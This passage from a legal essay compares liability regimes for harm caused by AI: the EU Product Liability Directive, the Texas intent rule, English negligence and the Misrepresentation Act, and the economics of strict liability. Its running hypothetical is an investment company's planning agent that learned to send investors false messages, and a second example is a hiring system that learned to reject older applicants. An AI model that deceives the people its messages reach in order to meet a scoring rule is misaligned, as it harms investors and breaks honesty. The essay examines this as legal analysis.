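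The law is even less help to a claimant who has to prove knowledge. If investors sue for fraud and the company answers that nobody who worked there knew the messages were false, it is denying something the investors must prove, not raising the AI's autonomy as a defence.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes the need to prove fault for some kinds of harm. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect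 or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, but the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive would suit the Law Commission's example of a cleaning robot that injured an infant for reasons nobody could discover, but not the case of the investor messages, because it does not compensate people who have only lost money.

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

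The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable and would void contracts that pass the cost on to others. In a second model law, on product liability, the Institute (2026) argues that developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data and test results. This argument is persuasive when a model helps someone build a weapon, but much less so for the investment company, whose own engineer chose the scoring rule. A law aimed only at developers could leave the company that caused the harm under the existing rules and make a supplier pay for a campaign it did not know about.

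### Texas keeps the question of intent

By contrast, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the defendant 60 days to fix the alleged violation.

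Suppose a company trains software to pick applicants who will stay for many years, and the software learns to reject people over 55. If nobody at the company wanted or noticed this, the company has not broken the Texas prohibition. Applicants might still sue under federal law, as in *Mobley v Workday*, where the surviving claims do not require a discriminatory purpose. If managers later see the pattern and keep the software because they prefer younger staff, they have the intent the Texas prohibition requires. If they keep it only because replacing it would be expensive, it is much less clear whether they have that intent.

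Supporters of an intent test can say that it protects companies from liability for statistical differences they did not choose, and keeps the word "discrimination" for people who deserve it. But the Texas rule leaves out emergent aims, where AI makes the biggest difference. It also gives companies less reason to look for patterns that they would then have to explain.

### The investor messages without a guilty mind

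Under English law, an investor who put money into the company after reading a false message has several possible routes that do not depend on section 89:

| Route | What somebody must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a careless system and a loss it caused | Good prospects once complaints rose |
| *Misrepresentation Act 1967* | A false statement by the company led the investor to make a contract with it | Damages, unless the company proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement |
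| Financial Conduct Authority rules | The message was misleading | A breach, with damages for private investors unless the company took reasonable steps |
| Strict product liability | A defective product caused injury or property damage | No claim for lost money |
| Failure to prevent fraud | An associated person committed a listed fraud | Not guilty, unless someone such as the clerk was dishonest |

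A negligence claim does not require any one person to have known all four pieces of information. The investor's lawyer can argue that a careful company would have had somebody open the log and follow up when complaints rose from 5 to 40 a month. It does not matter that the sales director never saw the complaints, because the failure to tell her is part of the carelessness.

The investor must still show that a false message caused her loss. If she kept the message, this may be easy. If she deleted it and the company has no copy, the log does not help her much. Only 12 of the 100 messages sampled were false, so hers was probably accurate.

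The Misrepresentation Act is better for the investor on the burden of proof. Once she proves that the company made a false statement that led her to sign, the company must prove that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds, or pay damages. That would be hard to prove for a message nobody at the company had read. She might also be able to cancel the investment and get her money back, even if the company had been careful. Both remedies depend on the court accepting that the software's statement was the company's, which no English case has settled.

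The difference between negligence and strict liability is clearest the first time a system goes wrong. If the company had carefully tested and monitored the system, a negligence claim over its first false message would fail. Under strict liability the company would still have to pay, because somebody has to bear the loss and the company chose to use the software.

### Does strict liability deter too much?

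Bathaee objects that strict liability makes sense only if a company can predict what its product will do. A maker of cigarette lighters knows roughly how many people its lighters will burn, so it can change the design or buy insurance. If nobody can foresee how an opaque system will fail, its maker cannot know which precaution to take, even under the threat of liability. Large companies could absorb the risk, but new ones might stay out of the market.

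A good reply is that liability also affects whether a company uses the software at all. Suppose the investment company's software brings in £40,000 a month more than letters written by staff. Proper checking would cost £20,000 a month and cut investors' monthly losses from £100,000 to £30,000. The company would pay for checking under either rule. Under negligence, it would owe nothing more and keep £20,000. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay the remaining £30,000, which would leave it £10,000 worse off, so it would go back to letters. On these figures that is the better outcome, because checking and the remaining losses total £50,000 a month, more than the extra £40,000 the software brings in.

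If the software also saves customers £25,000 a month in fees, it becomes worth having. But the company does not receive that £25,000, so strict liability still leads it to stop using the software. Strict liability therefore risks over-deterrence when much of the benefit goes to other people. This could be true of many uses of AI in medicine or education, but probably not of software that pushes investments.

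At one end of his own scheme, Bathaee would make users broadly liable for autonomous systems in dangerous or highly interconnected settings, which he says would be equivalent to strict liability. Petrin also supports a compromise. He thinks a general rule of strict liability for AI would be hard to justify because the risks vary so much between uses, but that narrow rules for particular applications may be appropriate.

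Negligence can be hard to prove because a claimant may not be able to find out what went wrong inside an opaque system. She may need to pay experts to examine it, and the company holds the records. A developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen exactly how the harm came about. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, responds that accepting this argument would put responsibility in the wrong place. English law already limits the argument because, as the Law Commission explains, the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact mechanism need not be.

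In the investor-messages case, the planning agent's opacity should not defeat the investor's claim. The investor need not explain how the agent learned to prefer false statements, but must show that the company had an easy way to discover them and did not use it. The cleaning-robot case is harder because the robot's makers appear to have done everything a careful company would do. In such cases, a presumption like those in the Product Liability Directive is better than requiring a parent to explain a neural network.

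### Fraud, accident and the price of not asking

Two investment companies use software that makes the same false statement to investors, costing each company's investors £2 million. The first company's sales director deliberately requested the false statement, while the second company's software learned to make it and nobody noticed for a week. Under strict liability, each company owes £2 million. This compensates the investors properly but does not distinguish fraud from accident.

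Some penalties and remedies also depend on the defendant's state of mind. In American copyright law, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin point out that a language model cannot infringe wilfully, and would look at whether the humans behind it acted reasonably. But a company that chooses training data carelessly has not necessarily decided to copy a book without paying. American juries can usually award punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly blameworthy conduct. In England, a company that has committed deceit cannot reduce the damages by arguing that its victim should have been more careful.

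Customers and business partners also take a fraud conviction as evidence that a company was dishonest. If courts could convict careful companies of fraud, a conviction would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. The approach Gervais and Nay propose could avoid this, because a court would decide separately for each legal purpose whether software's conduct counts as intentional.

The usual reply is that the law can have rules that require intent alongside rules that do not. Investors can recover their money without proving intent, regulators can fine a company for misleading messages, and prosecutors can reserve fraud charges for cases where somebody lied. A judge who sentences a company for a lesser offence can still treat deliberate conduct as an aggravating factor. Accurate names for offences also help. The name "failure to prevent fraud", for example, refers to poor control over staff and does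 not imply that the company lied.

This works only if someone continues to investigate intent. A prosecutor with a small budget will be tempted to charge the offence that is easier to prove, and a guilty company will gladly accept that charge. If the first company in the example compensates its investors and pays a fine for misleading messages, its sales director's request may never become known, and she may be running another company's campaign the following year.
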